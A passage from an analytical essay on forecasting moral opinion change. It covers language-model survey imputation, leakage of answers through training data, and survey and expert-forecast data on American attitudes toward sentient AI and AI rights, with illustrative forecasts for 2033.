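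Older people had lived through more of the changes but were no more accurate than younger ones. Women were no better than men at judging changes in attitudes to gender, and people's own views made little difference to their accuracy. Mastroianni and Dana attributed the errors to a shared stereotype of a very conservative past and a much more liberal present. A second study supported this. People exaggerated shifts in the liberal direction, and more so on questions they associated more strongly with politics. They also slightly underestimated how liberal opinion is today.

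These two mistakes can cancel out in a forecast. Suppose support for some practice rose from 40 to 55 percent in thirty years, but a forecaster believes it rose from 20 to 50. Extending either trend for another ten years gives 60 percent. Correcting only one mistake makes the forecast worse. If the forecaster looks up the current figure but still relies on memory for the pace, the forecast becomes 65 percent.

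The fastest changes are an exception. In 1990, 40 to 50 percent of Americans said they would oppose a close relative marrying someone who was Black, Hispanic or Asian. Opposition has since fallen below 10 percent, and people underestimated the drop, as they did the rise in support for same-sex marriage. A forecaster who misjudged past changes in this way would tend to expect too much change on ordinary questions and too little on the few where opinion moves very fast.

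Vartanova and colleagues, who think the public's picture is mostly accurate, offer another explanation for the worst errors. When people have little direct evidence about what others think, they may infer from the news how opinion should have changed. After many mass shootings, for example, they may assume that support for gun control has grown. Changes in the law can also mislead people. Mastroianni describes a study by Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, who questioned Americans before and after the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. People's own support hadn't changed, but they believed that other people's had risen.

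Mastroianni and Dana also worry that misperceptions could "turn imaginary trends into real ones", because people change when they think others are changing. If so, a well-publicised forecast of rising acceptance might contribute to that rise. Their evidence that people change in this way is indirect. Participants said that Congress would be more justified in limiting immigration if support for limits had risen than if it had fallen, but this is a judgement about Congress and doesn't show that anyone's own opinion changed.

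This research also hasn't tested whether being wrong about the past leads people to make wrong forecasts. The tournaments can't show this, because the organisers gave everyone the past data and nobody had to rely on memory.

### Language models that complete a survey

Computer models can use the whole survey record instead of relying on anyone's memory. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) combined a language model with the answers of 68,846 people to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021. The language model turned the wording of each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings got similar lists. The researchers also gave each respondent and each survey year a list, starting with random values. Training adjusted those values until all the lists together reproduced the answers people gave.

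Kim and Lee then hid some of the answers and had the model predict them. Their score for individual answers is how often the model gives a higher chance of "yes" to a randomly chosen person who said yes than to a randomly chosen person who said no. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

| What the model had to predict | Score |
|---|---|
| Scattered missing answers | 0.868 |
| A question in a year between two years with data | 0.868 |
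| A question in a year before all its data | 0.842 |
| A question in a year after all its data | 0.852 |
| A question with no data from any year | 0.701 |

The model scored a high 0.852 on the fourth task, which Kim and Lee call forecasting, but it had access to the other answers that the same people gave in the same year. To predict views of same-sex marriage in 2010, it could use what respondents said that year about religion, sex and politics. A forecaster in 1990 would not have had those answers. Kim and Lee recognise that closely related questions could reveal the answer, so they repeated the test with whole groups of related questions removed, but the model still had the respondents' other answers.

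The score also measures only how well the model ranks people by how likely they are to say yes. If the model made every respondent 10 points too likely to say yes, the score would stay the same, but the predicted national share would be 10 points too high. Kim and Lee do compare predicted national shares with actual ones, and report strong results for missing years. But when they scrambled the numbers that stood for the survey years, the score for individuals fell only from 0.857 to 0.849, so it depended very little on the date, which is central to a forecast of change.

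The score that applies to a moral question nobody has asked before is 0.701, well above guessing, though Kim and Lee call it "modest".

Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans came closer to a real forecast. They had a language model answer questions about the COVID-19 pandemic as a liberal or a conservative would. Its training text ended before the pandemic, so it couldn't have learned the answers from polls. They tested whether it could predict how the two groups would differ, which is easier to guess than how far opinion in the whole country will move.

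### When the training text contains the answer

A language model may produce an excellent forecast of a past change in opinion without any ability to forecast, because its training text describes the outcome. People similarly find an outcome obvious once they know it. Suppose someone asks a model trained on text up to 2025 to imagine that it is 2008 and forecast support for same-sex marriage in 2016. The training text includes Gallup's figure of 61 percent. Deleting the figure wouldn't help much, because the text also includes coverage of the Supreme Court's ruling and many articles about how quickly opinion had changed. Telling the model to ignore everything after 2008 doesn't remove any of this information from it.

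The cleanest way to avoid the problem is to ask for forecasts before anyone knows the answer. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) tested twelve language models this way on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The models' combined forecast was about as accurate as that of the 925 people who took part. But *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) says that language models had struggled a year earlier to come close to a human crowd. Averaging twelve models may explain the difference, or 31 questions may be too few to tell how the models compare with the crowd. Both studies cover events in general, so they tell us little about forecasting moral opinion.

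A second design uses surveys that came out after the model's training ended. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much care this takes. The researchers had two models fill in missing answers in a German election survey from early 2025. One model's training text ended in June 2024, so it can't have included the results. The other model came out in July 2025, a month after the survey data, and its makers have not said when its training text ended. Only an American health survey, whose data came out in August 2025, was certain to be absent from that model's training text. The researchers point out that even a published end date may be wrong.

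They also used the same ten questions from the German survey's 2021 and 2025 rounds, and chose them using only the 2021 data. This guards against a subtler leak, in which researchers who already know the results pick questions that suit the model. If a model does much better on the 2021 round than on the 2025 one, leaked answers are a likely reason, although opinion may have been harder to predict in 2025.

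When a model's training text may have included the results, researchers have to look for signs of memorisation. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested four models against an international survey published in early 2024. According to their developers, only one of the four was trained solely on text from before then. The researchers reasoned that a model repeating memorised results would predict each country's result almost exactly. They also removed or altered information in the prompts to see how the predictions changed. These checks can rule out simple copying, but they are less able to rule out a vague memory of the results, which could improve a model's estimates without making them exact.

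Predicting change is also a different task from predicting differences between countries or tracking current opinion. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion* (2026) studies tracking, comparing exit polls from the 2024 American presidential election with models' estimates of how favourably voters saw the candidates. A model with internet access could follow opinion almost as it changes by looking up recent polls, which doesn't require any ability to predict future ones.

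None of these tests scored a language model's advance forecast of how a moral opinion would change. Long-range forecasts are especially hard to test. If a model's training text ends in 2024, researchers can fairly test its two-year forecasts in 2026, but they would have to wait until 2044 to test its twenty-year forecasts. To run a fair twenty-year test today, they would need a model trained only on text from before October 2006. Newer models may well forecast better than the ones in these studies, but researchers would have to wait just as long to test them.

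### Poll results on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms avoid the problem of leaked answers because people make their forecasts before the result exists and the platform records them. Some of the questions are about polls. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites one from the betting site Polymarket on whether Joe Biden's approval rating would reach another record low in June 2024. However, presidential approval is not a moral opinion, and one question about one month can't show how accurate a platform is. None of the studies discussed here scores a platform's forecasts of moral opinion, so we can't yet say how good those forecasts are.

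Short-horizon questions of this kind would reveal little even if there were many of them. Suppose true support for same-sex marriage is 65 percent, and a platform asks whether Gallup's next annual poll will show at least 66. A forecaster knows that true support will rise by one point, to 66 percent, which is four times the usual yearly change. Because the poll has a margin of error of 4 points, the answer will still be yes only about 60 percent of the time.

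Platforms often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If the true probability of yes is 60 percent, a forecaster who knows this and says 60 percent averages 0.24, while someone who knows nothing and says 50 percent scores 0.25. Showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take nearly 400 such questions.

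The test is much more decisive over a longer horizon. Extending Gallup's long-run trend gives about 70 percent support for same-sex marriage in 2030, while extending its recent trend gives about 59 percent. If a forecasting platform asked today whether support will be at least 65 percent in Gallup's 2030 poll, that poll alone would probably show which forecast was closer.

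## Attitudes toward digital minds: what has been measured and what has been forecast

Forecasters of attitudes toward digital minds have only a few years of survey data. The main series is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the research organisation Sentience Institute has run in the United States since 2021. Several of its questions are about "sentient" AI, meaning systems that can have feelings such as pleasure or pain.

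### What Americans told AIMS

The first wave of the AIMS survey questioned 1,232 adults in November and December 2021, and *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) gives the results. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on a wave of 1,099 adults from the same months of 2024. Sentience Institute ran another wave in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results from it.

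| Percentage who say yes or agree | 2021 | Later wave |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI already exists | 18 | 17 (2024) |
| "Do you think it could ever be possible for robots/AIs to be sentient?" | 35 | 35 (2024) |
| "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs" | 37 | 38 (2023) |
| "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" | 58 | 66 (2024) |

The figures for legal rights and a ban leave out people who chose "no opinion", which makes support look higher. With those people included, 32 percent of adults supported legal rights in 2021 and 48 percent supported a ban. The questions about whether sentient AI exists or is possible had a "not sure" option instead, and in 2024 about four in ten people chose it on each question.

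Beliefs about AI sentience hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, even though OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that period. A 2021 forecast of no change would have been off by about one point on whether sentient AI exists and by almost nothing on whether it is possible.

Support for a ban rose by 8 points over three years, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 or 5. But AIMS ran two surveys in 2023, and the published figures for that year are 62 and 69 percent. Unless the wording differed, that 7-point gap within one year makes the three-year rise look less reliable.

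It is also unclear what moral views the rise reflects, since someone might want a ban to protect humans from sentient machines or to protect the machines from suffering. AIMS found that Americans felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021 and were also more concerned about its welfare, so both motives may have grown.

### The same public, different answers

In 2024 Sentience Institute put the AIMS questions to a second sample, of 1,510 American adults from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. In this sample, 57 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, 9 points lower than in the main sample. The choice of sample made a bigger difference than three years of change in opinion. The Prolific respondents also showed less moral concern for AI, and differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4 percent of that gap.

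This matters for another repeated survey, by Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University. They asked nearly 500 Americans in 2021, and a different group of nearly 500 in 2023, whether an AI able to do any intellectual task a human can do should have the same rights as a human being. Opposition grew, according to TBR News Media's *SBU News*, during a period when moral concern rose in AIMS. Both findings could be right, since people can want machines treated better without wanting them to have equal rights. But Jones and Skiena used Google Surveys for the first group and Prolific for the second, because Google had closed its service. If Prolific respondents are less sympathetic to AI than Google Surveys respondents, the switch may have produced some or all of the change.

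Wording matters even more. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Of the public, 31 percent agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, and 41 percent disagreed. Even among those who took a side, support was 43 percent, far below the 66 percent AIMS found six months later.

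The most recent poll, The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), found that 11 percent of registered voters in June 2026 thought advanced AI should one day qualify for personhood or legal rights. Another 77 percent said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 12 percent were unsure. Support for personhood or legal rights was 11 percent among both Republicans and Democrats.

AIMS in 2023 and a poll in 2026 asked different questions, so their results of 38 percent and 11 percent don't show that support for AI rights collapsed. AIMS asks people to suppose that the AI is sentient, while the 2026 poll asked about "advanced" AI and offered "a tool" as the alternative. Someone who believes that only a feeling machine could deserve rights, and that no machine will ever feel, could agree with the AIMS statement and still choose "a tool". The AIMS question comes closer to measuring moral opinion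 alone, because it removes the dispute about what machines can feel.

People asked to suppose that an AI is sentient still support only some protections for it, though. Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers and members of the public how an AI system should be treated if they were confident that it had subjective experience. Strong majorities wanted to hold such systems accountable for their actions. Respondents leaned toward some protections, such as protection by the law, but gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights such as voting, and "computing rights" such as access to energy. Among the public, 49 percent agreed with computing rights, compared with 35 percent of the researchers. Support for protecting these systems was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

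### Forecasts that missed the present

There is one small test of how well people can predict such answers. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus predicted the results of five questions over two weeks in March 2022, when Sentience Institute had collected the first AIMS data but not yet published them. Between 30 and 47 people forecast each question. The last column of the table counts people with no opinion as not agreeing.

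| Question | Median forecast (%) | AIMS result (%) | Counting "no opinion" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI could ever be possible | 39 | 35 | 35 |
| Ban the development of sentient AI | 24 | 58 | 48 |
| Legal rights for sentient AI | 15 | 37 | 32 |
| AI welfare is among the most important social issues | 4 | 30 | 27 |
| AI may harm future generations | 66 | 69 | 63 |

The forecasts missed by 18 points on average. Guessing 50 percent for every question would have missed by 15. Counting people with no opinion brings the average error down to about 14 points for both.

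The public had already answered the AIMS survey when the forecasters made their predictions, so the forecasters misjudged existing opinion rather than how fast it would change. Their errors were mostly in one direction, since they expected much less support for a ban, for rights and for AI welfare than AIMS found.

Sentience Institute's own researchers had made a similar mistake. Before collecting the data, they predicted 77 results, giving each a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing it. If they had judged those chances correctly, about 62 of the ranges would have contained the result, but only 53 did. In 18 of the 24 misses, the result was above the range.

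Part of the explanation may be that some people tend to agree with whatever survey statement they read, particularly on subjects they have never thought about. It is hard to believe that 30 percent of Americans with an opinion really ranked the welfare of robots among the most important social issues in the world in 2021. The forecast of 15 percent for legal rights was far from the AIMS result but would have been only 4 points off the June 2026 poll. The forecasters may have estimated reasonably well how many people seriously favour rights for AI, but misjudged how many would tick "somewhat agree".

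### When people expect the first digital mind

Attitudes may depend on whether people think a feeling machine has arrived, so it is useful to know when they expect one. Dreksler and colleagues asked about this in two ways. Some respondents gave the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. Others gave the year by which the chance would reach a certain level. These are the median answers:

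| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

The two groups agree closely, and both see a 50 percent chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2050. But the public's answers depended on how the question was asked. When asked for the probability by a given date, the public put it at 60 percent by 2100. When asked for the year by which a given probability would be reached, they chose 2075 for 90 percent. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people asked for years could not answer "never". The median member of the public saw a 25 percent chance that AI would never have subjective experience, and someone who thinks that can't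 consistently name any year for 90 percent.

A straight line between the median answers for 2034 and 2100 reaches 50 percent in about 2071 for the researchers and 2078 for the public. The real path may not be straight, and when Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the two ways of asking. Still, 2050 is probably somewhat early as a summary of what these people believe.

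When asked how many years it will take, AIMS respondents expect sentient AI much sooner, within two to five years. But in 2021 they put the chance of sentient AI within the next 100 years at 60 percent on average, close to the public's answer for 2100 in the other survey. People's probability estimates seem to be more consistent between surveys than their guesses at a date.

### What experts expect the public to think

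Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts to forecast public opinion. They surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics.

The participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning AI system created by 2040, and then describe the world ten years after its creation. "Citizens" meant human adults in countries where digital minds exist. About 50 people answered these questions. The last column gives the width of the range containing the middle half of their answers.

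| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median (%) | Mean (%) | Middle half (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| Citizens who favour basic protection from harm | 50 | 51.7 | 33.5 |
| Citizens who favour civil rights as well | 30 | 32.3 | 25 |
| Chance that digital mind rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5 | 43.5 | 58.8 |

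Only one participant in ten expected a majority to favour civil rights. The experts disagreed most about politics, and were evidently split on whether the issue was likely to become so contentious.

Experts who expected widespread belief in digital minds noted that people tend to see human traits in anything that behaves like a person, and that some already have friendships and romances with AI systems. Unlike animals, digital minds could also argue their own case. Other experts expected people to find the idea absurd, to reject it on religious grounds, or to think that only living things can feel. People who feel threatened by AI, or who profit from its work, would also have a motive not to believe in digital minds.

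Several experts thought developers would train their systems not to claim feelings or ask for rights, which would remove one of the main reasons to believe the systems have feelings. Participants' median estimates were still an 88 percent chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently say they had experiences, and a 70 percent chance that as many would say they deserved civil rights. If there are millions of digital minds, 10,000 would be a small share of them.

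Experts who expected public support for protecting digital minds from harm cited people's general dislike of suffering and the possibility that greater wealth could make society kinder. The main opposing reason was that people condemn factory farms but keep buying their products. This is a good reason to doubt that public support would lead to protection, but a weaker reason to expect little support, which was the subject of the question.

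Giving digital minds civil rights would require people to spend more money and give up more control than protecting digital minds from harm would, and some experts noted that protection from harm has often come first historically. Past movements for civil rights and for women's equality were highly contentious politically, but new issues have to compete for attention with wars, job losses and the subjects parties always argue about. One suggestion was that the American left might hesitate at first, because it associates digital minds with the technology industry, but eventually take up the cause.

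Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Most participants had some connection to effective altruism, the online forum LessWrong or AI safety, where people tend to take the subject seriously. Caviola and Saad can't tell whether the bias comes from like-minded people reinforcing each other's views or from participants becoming concerned after studying the arguments. Either way, people who find the case for digital minds convincing may overestimate how many others will.

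Caviola and Saad cite a 2025 study by Ladak and Caviola in which people imagined a future where all the relevant experts were sure that certain very human-like AI systems had subjective experience. Most still doubted that the systems would have much of it, which suggests that expert agreement alone wouldn't persuade the public. This doesn't contradict the 60 percent forecast, because someone can believe that a digital mind exists and think its experiences are faint.

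### Why these forecasts are hard to score

The forecasts apply only if someone has built a digital mind by 2040. The same experts gave that a median chance of about 40 percent, and a lower chance if the digital mind must also be based on machine learning. By their own estimate, then, it will probably never be possible to score the forecasts.

Even if a digital mind arrives, people may not agree that it has. Dreksler and colleagues found that the median respondent in each group saw only a 60 percent chance that we would be able to tell. Suppose some people date the first digital mind to 2030, others date it to 2040, and the rest say that none exists. The first group would check the forecast against a poll in 2040 and the second against a poll in 2050. The third would say that there was nothing to check and that members of the public who believed in digital minds were wrong.

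The forecasts also don't specify a survey question. The experts predicted that 30 percent of citizens would favour civil rights, but AIMS found 37 percent support for legal rights in 2021, while the 2026 poll found 11 percent. The forecast therefore implies that support will be lower after digital minds arrive if compared with AIMS, but that it will nearly triple if compared with the 2026 poll. "Legal rights" may sound milder than "civil rights", which would explain part of the gap with AIMS, but a forecaster can't say in advance how much.

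Few of the experts may hold the view that the median represents, so scoring each expert separately would also be fairer. If one expert expects 20 percent support for protection from harm and another expects 80, their median is 50. If the true figure is 20, the first expert was exactly right, but the median was 30 points too high.

For the same reason, the median forecast of 50 percent support for protection doesn't mean experts expect a polarized public. An expert who thinks support will be either 20 or 80 percent, but doesn't know which, might reasonably answer 50 while expecting a lopsided majority. And even if support did reach 50 percent, the two halves might hold their views weakly. Caviola and Saad expect deep disagreement in society to be "a defining feature", citing polls in which people already give different answers. But at present the public looks more undecided than polarized.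 "Not sure" was the most common answer when AIMS asked in 2024 whether sentient AI is possible, and Democrats and Republicans did not differ at all on AI rights in June 2026.

The 37.5 percent chance of a major political fight is even harder to judge. It is one probability for one event, so neither outcome would show that it was wrong, and there is no standard way to measure which five issues are the most contentious.

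The only predictions in the survey that can be scored so far are about other experts' answers. Participants guessed the median estimate that others in their field would give for how many citizens would believe in digital minds. The average guesses were 4 to 8 points too low, which is fairly accurate but only shows that participants can estimate their colleagues' views.

Caviola and Saad recommend that future surveys include short-term questions, such as whether digital mind rights will become politically salient within two years. Scoring forecasts on that question would first require a definition of "salient." Forecasts of answers to an AIMS question would be easier to score because the wording already exists. For example, support for legal rights for sentient AI was 38 percent in 2023, so a forecast of no change would also be 38 percent. Forecasters who expect a different figure could state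 it before the results of a new wave are released.

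## Applying the methods to digital minds

The AIMS question on legal rights for sentient AI has a fixed wording and two published results. Among people with an opinion, 37 percent supported such rights in late 2021 and 38 percent did in spring 2023. A forecaster can use these results to predict support in spring 2033, ten years after the second survey. Such forecasts illustrate how the methods behave and are not meant for planning.

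### Three forecasts for 2033

The two surveys were about 17 months apart, or 1.4 years, so a trend line rises by 0.7 points a year:

$$38 + \frac{38 - 37}{1.4} \times 10 \approx 45$$

This forecast has a very large margin of error, 34 points. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, report an effective sample of 942 for the first survey, meaning that its 1,232 weighted answers were as informative as 942 from a simple random sample. About 815 of those had an opinion on legal rights. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), under the same title, report an effective sample of 1,109 for the second survey, or about 960 if the same share had an opinion. The rise of 1 point between the surveys therefore has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The forecast extends that rise over ten years, which is seven times the gap between the surveys,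 so the error also grows sevenfold. Uncertainty about the starting level accounts for the rest of the 34 points.

The generational forecast needs an age gap, which has to come from a different question. In the June 2026 poll by The Center Square, 21 percent of registered voters aged 18 to 29 thought advanced AI should eventually qualify for legal rights or personhood, compared with 11 percent of all voters. If a fifth of voters are under 30, the others average 8 or 9 percent, and the gap is about 12 points. With 2 percent of adults replaced each year, the change over ten years is:

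$$0.02 \times 12 \times 10 = 2.4 \text{ points}$$

That gives a forecast of 40 percent. The age gap may be wider on the AIMS question, where support is higher. Replacement would add 5 points in ten years if the gap were 25 points, and nothing if there were no gap.

The forecaster can use Rosenfeld's figures for the General Social Survey as a base rate. The median attitude moved 2.4 points in a decade, but this is the size of the change without its direction, so the central forecast is no change. Ninety-five percent of attitudes moved by less than 0.97 points a year, which gives a range of about 10 points either way over a decade.

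| Method | Forecast for 2033 (%) | Range (%) | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | 45 | 11 to 79 | Sampling error in the two surveys |
| Generational replacement | 40 | 38 to 43 | Different sizes of age gap |
| Base rate | 38 | 28 to 48 | How far most other attitudes move in ten years |

The central forecasts differ by only 7 points, but this agreement is mostly luck. If the second survey had found 36 percent, which is well within its margin of error, the trend line would give 29 percent for 2033, while the other two forecasts would fall by 2 points.

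The ranges differ far more, because each method leaves out something different. The generational range is narrow only because the method assumes that nobody changes their mind. The trend-line range assumes that opinion is moving in a straight line and that sampling error is the only source of uncertainty about its slope. The base-rate range is the most useful of the three, since it reflects everything that moved other opinions, but it will be too narrow for an exceptional issue. In Gallup's polls, 27 percent of Americans supported same-sex marriage in 1996. The base-rate method would have given a range of 19 to 35 percent for 2004, when support was 42 percent.

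### Why the trend line can't be trusted yet

Answers to other questions in the same two surveys moved the other way. The share who agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 75 to 71 percent, and extending that decline in a straight line gives about 43 percent by 2033. If both trends continued until then, slightly more Americans would want legal rights for sentient AIs than would think they deserve respect, which is hard to believe.

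Most of the apparent change between the 2021 and 2023 surveys is probably noise. Pauketat and colleagues found significant changes in nine of 93 comparisons, and they warn against reading trends from two waves. Pauketat later wrote in a summary of the project that moral concern for AI welfare had risen significantly over the same period. These statements can both be true, since concern for AIs is not the same as support for particular policies, but forecasters would get different slopes depending on which measure they chose.

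A short trend line can forecast badly, as it did for a better-known question about AI. According to Gallup (2026), 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, and 31 percent thought so in 2025. Extending that fall by one year gives between 26 and 27 percent for 2026. The actual figure was 39 percent, so the trend line missed by about 12 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 8.

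Eleven yearly surveys, each about the size of the AIMS surveys, would shrink the margin on a ten-year forecast from 34 points to about 5, if opinion followed a straight line. The bigger risk is that it won't. Gallup had 26 years of data on same-sex marriage by 2022, and a straight line through them still missed by 13 points four years later.

Another problem is that many people answering AIMS may not have thought about sentient AI before. Pauketat and colleagues report that, on average, 18 percent chose "no opinion" on the group of questions that includes legal rights, compared with 4 percent on similar questions about animals. They also suspect that some people agreed with statements simply because the whole survey was about sentient AI, and that others misunderstood "moral circle" and "welfare", which the survey didn't define. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) adds that a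 similar survey on factory farming by the same institute had failed to replicate.

This bias probably distorts the trend in support as well as the level, because it changes as people become familiar with a subject and form views. Suppose 40 percent of respondents have no real view and half of them happen to agree with the statement, while 30 percent of the others agree after thinking about it. The survey finds 38 percent support (20 + 18). If the first group later forms views in the same proportions as the second, support falls to 30 percent, although nobody who had a considered view has changed it.

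### The same question about different machines

AIMS defines "robots/AIs" for respondents as intelligent things that humans have built, including robots, virtual copies of human brains and computer programs that solve problems, whether they exist now or only in the future. This definition can stay the same for decades while people's idea of a typical AI changes. Someone answering in 2021 might have pictured a film android or a robot vacuum cleaner, whereas someone answering now is more likely to picture a chatbot.

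This matters more because people feel differently about different kinds of AI. Respondents to the 2021 survey said how much moral concern people should show for eleven kinds, from factory robots to exact digital copies of human brains. Concern tended to be higher for the kinds that people saw as more connected to humans.

In an invented example, 20 percent of people would support rights for a sentient cleaning robot and 50 percent would support them for a sentient companion that talks. If half the respondents picture the robot and half picture the companion, measured support is 35 percent. If everyone later pictures the companion, it rises to 50 percent, even though no one's view of either machine has changed. That 15-point rise is larger than the change in almost any moral opinion over a decade.

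A forecaster only has to predict the survey answer, whatever people have in mind when they give it, but that requires predicting what AI systems will be like in 2033 and which of them people will know about. Forecasters of opinion on same-sex marriage did not have this task, since gay couples in 2015 were much the same as in 1996.

The changes that AIMS did detect fit this worry. Between 2021 and 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, Americans came to see AI as more threatening and more capable of analytical thought. They also reported hearing more about AI and thought it was more likely to become sentient within 100 years. These are all perceptions of AI or of the news. The only significant change in moral attitudes that Pauketat and colleagues single out was greater concern for animal-like companion robots.

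Comparing concern for the eleven kinds of AI over time could help separate changes in people's moral views from changes in the AIs themselves. An exact digital copy of a human brain will mean roughly the same thing in 2033 as it did in 2021, but "complex language algorithms", another item on the list, already suggests something much more capable than it did then. If concern rises for language algorithms but not for digital brains, the most likely cause is that the algorithms have changed. If it rises equally for both, people's moral views have probably changed.

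### Why younger adults might favour AI rights

When *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* appeared in 2024, there was little or no research on which groups accept AI consciousness or think it would matter morally. The figure of 21 percent among voters under 30 is therefore valuable, though it comes from one poll. The poll had 2,585 respondents, probably including a few hundred under 30, so the margin of error on the 21 percent is about 4 points. The difference from older voters is too large to be chance alone.

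Racial makeup could explain part of the gap between voters under 30 and older voters. Support was 24 percent among Black respondents, who may make up a larger share of young voters. But if their share were 5 points higher among voters under 30, this would account for less than one point of the gap.

Young adults have mixed views of AI. In February 2026 YouGov (2026) found them more likely than older Americans to have used AI and to trust it. In the same month Pew Research Center (2026) found younger adults more wary of what AI will do to society, and to them personally, over the next 20 years. Young people may trust a chatbot's answers and still fear for their jobs. Neither trust nor fear is much help in forecasting views on rights, since people who fear AI may want to keep it under control and those who trust it may see it as a good tool.

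People may become less open to unusual ideas as they get older. If this age effect explains the gap on rights, generational replacement would add little support. If the gap is instead a cohort effect, support will rise slowly, as in the forecast above, provided that later cohorts hold the same views.

The age gap might also come from chatbot use. Adults under 50 are the most likely to use chatbots, but use is rising in every age group, according to Pew Research Center (2026). If, to use invented figures, using chatbots made people 10 points more likely to support AI rights, and the share of adults who use them grew from 50 to 80 percent, support would rise by 3 points. Replacement at 2.4 points a decade would take more than twelve years to produce that rise, while use could spread that far in three or four. The age gap would also shrink as older people caught up in chatbot use, so a forecaster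 watching only the gap might conclude that support was about to stall.

Some evidence suggests that using AI does not by itself increase moral consideration for it. In the 2021 AIMS data, owning a robot or an AI device did not predict moral consideration, whereas exposure to stories and information about AI predicted five of six measures of it. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that narratives may influence opinion more than ownership does. But their exposure measure partly reflects use, because one of the two questions it averages asks how often people interact with AI or robotic devices that respond to them. Also, most devices people owned in 2021 were unlike a chatbot that discusses its own feelings.

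Following the same people over several years would be the best way to choose between these explanations. Surveys that sample different people each time can show that the gap has narrowed, but not whether older people changed their minds after they started using chatbots.

Whichever explanation is right, replacement is slow compared with AI development. At 2 percent a year, about 3 percent of adults were replaced between the first two AIMS surveys, and ChatGPT was released in that time. About a fifth will have been replaced between 2023 and 2033. The people who will turn 18 by then are now roughly 11 to 17, and many will have talked to chatbots since childhood. Forecasters have very little basis for assuming that they will answer like today's 25-year-olds.

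Events can also change opinion much more in a single year than replacement does. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 percent between 2025 and 2026. Among all adults it rose by 8 points, of which replacement could have contributed at most 2.

### Are digital minds more like animals or gay people?

The base-rate forecast treats opinion on AI rights like opinion on any other issue. To use a narrower reference class, a forecaster has to decide which issues AI rights resembles, and the obvious candidates lead to quite different forecasts.

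Many people seem to see animals as the closest comparison to digital minds, because humans profit from treating both as property. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* argues that businesses and governments would have financial reasons not to recognise AI consciousness. Protecting AI welfare could limit how they train and use their systems, and consumers and investors would bear some of the cost. The article also notes that people generally agree that pigs feel pain but disagree strongly about how to treat them. If the comparison holds, people who agreed that AI systems were conscious would still disagree about how much their experiences matter and what protection they should have.

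AIMS respondents gave more moral consideration to animals than to sentient AIs, even though the questions described the AIs as able to suffer. Those who cared more about one tended to care more about the other, and vegans showed more concern for AIs than other people did. This suggests that growing concern for animals might carry over to AIs. But vegans are too few to move the national average, and people who are generally sympathetic may simply show concern in both sets of answers.

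Support for giving animals the same rights as people rose by about a percentage point a year in Gallup's polls between 2008 and 2015, even though the rate of vegetarianism has stayed flat. Support for AI rights could rise too. At the same pace, the AIMS figure would reach 48 percent by 2033, perhaps with very little change in how people treat machines.

Unlike animals, AI systems could argue their own case. People may also treat AI better than their beliefs require, whereas they treat animals worse. PRISM's interview summary *Lucius Caviola* mentions experiments in which people refused to harm an AI in economic games even though they said it wasn't conscious. Being considerate in a game is probably much easier than giving up meat, so this behaviour may not last once kindness to machines requires more sacrifice.

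The comparison with gay people is based mainly on personal contact, since some people now have friendships with chatbots. Pauketat describes research on heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion chatbot, and treats digital companionship as an emerging form of relationship. If support for AI rights rose by 1.7 points a year, as support for same-sex marriage did in Gallup's polls between 1996 and 2022, it would reach 55 percent by 2033.

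But someone whose brother came out already knew that he had thoughts and feelings, and contact with him changed their view of gay people. Long conversations with a chatbot don't settle whether it feels anything, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing and could do so convincingly whether or not it had any. Some people may deny that an AI is conscious however closely it resembles a human. According to the summary of Caviola's interview, people tend to deny consciousness even to a perfect emulation of a human brain because of "biological chauvinism."

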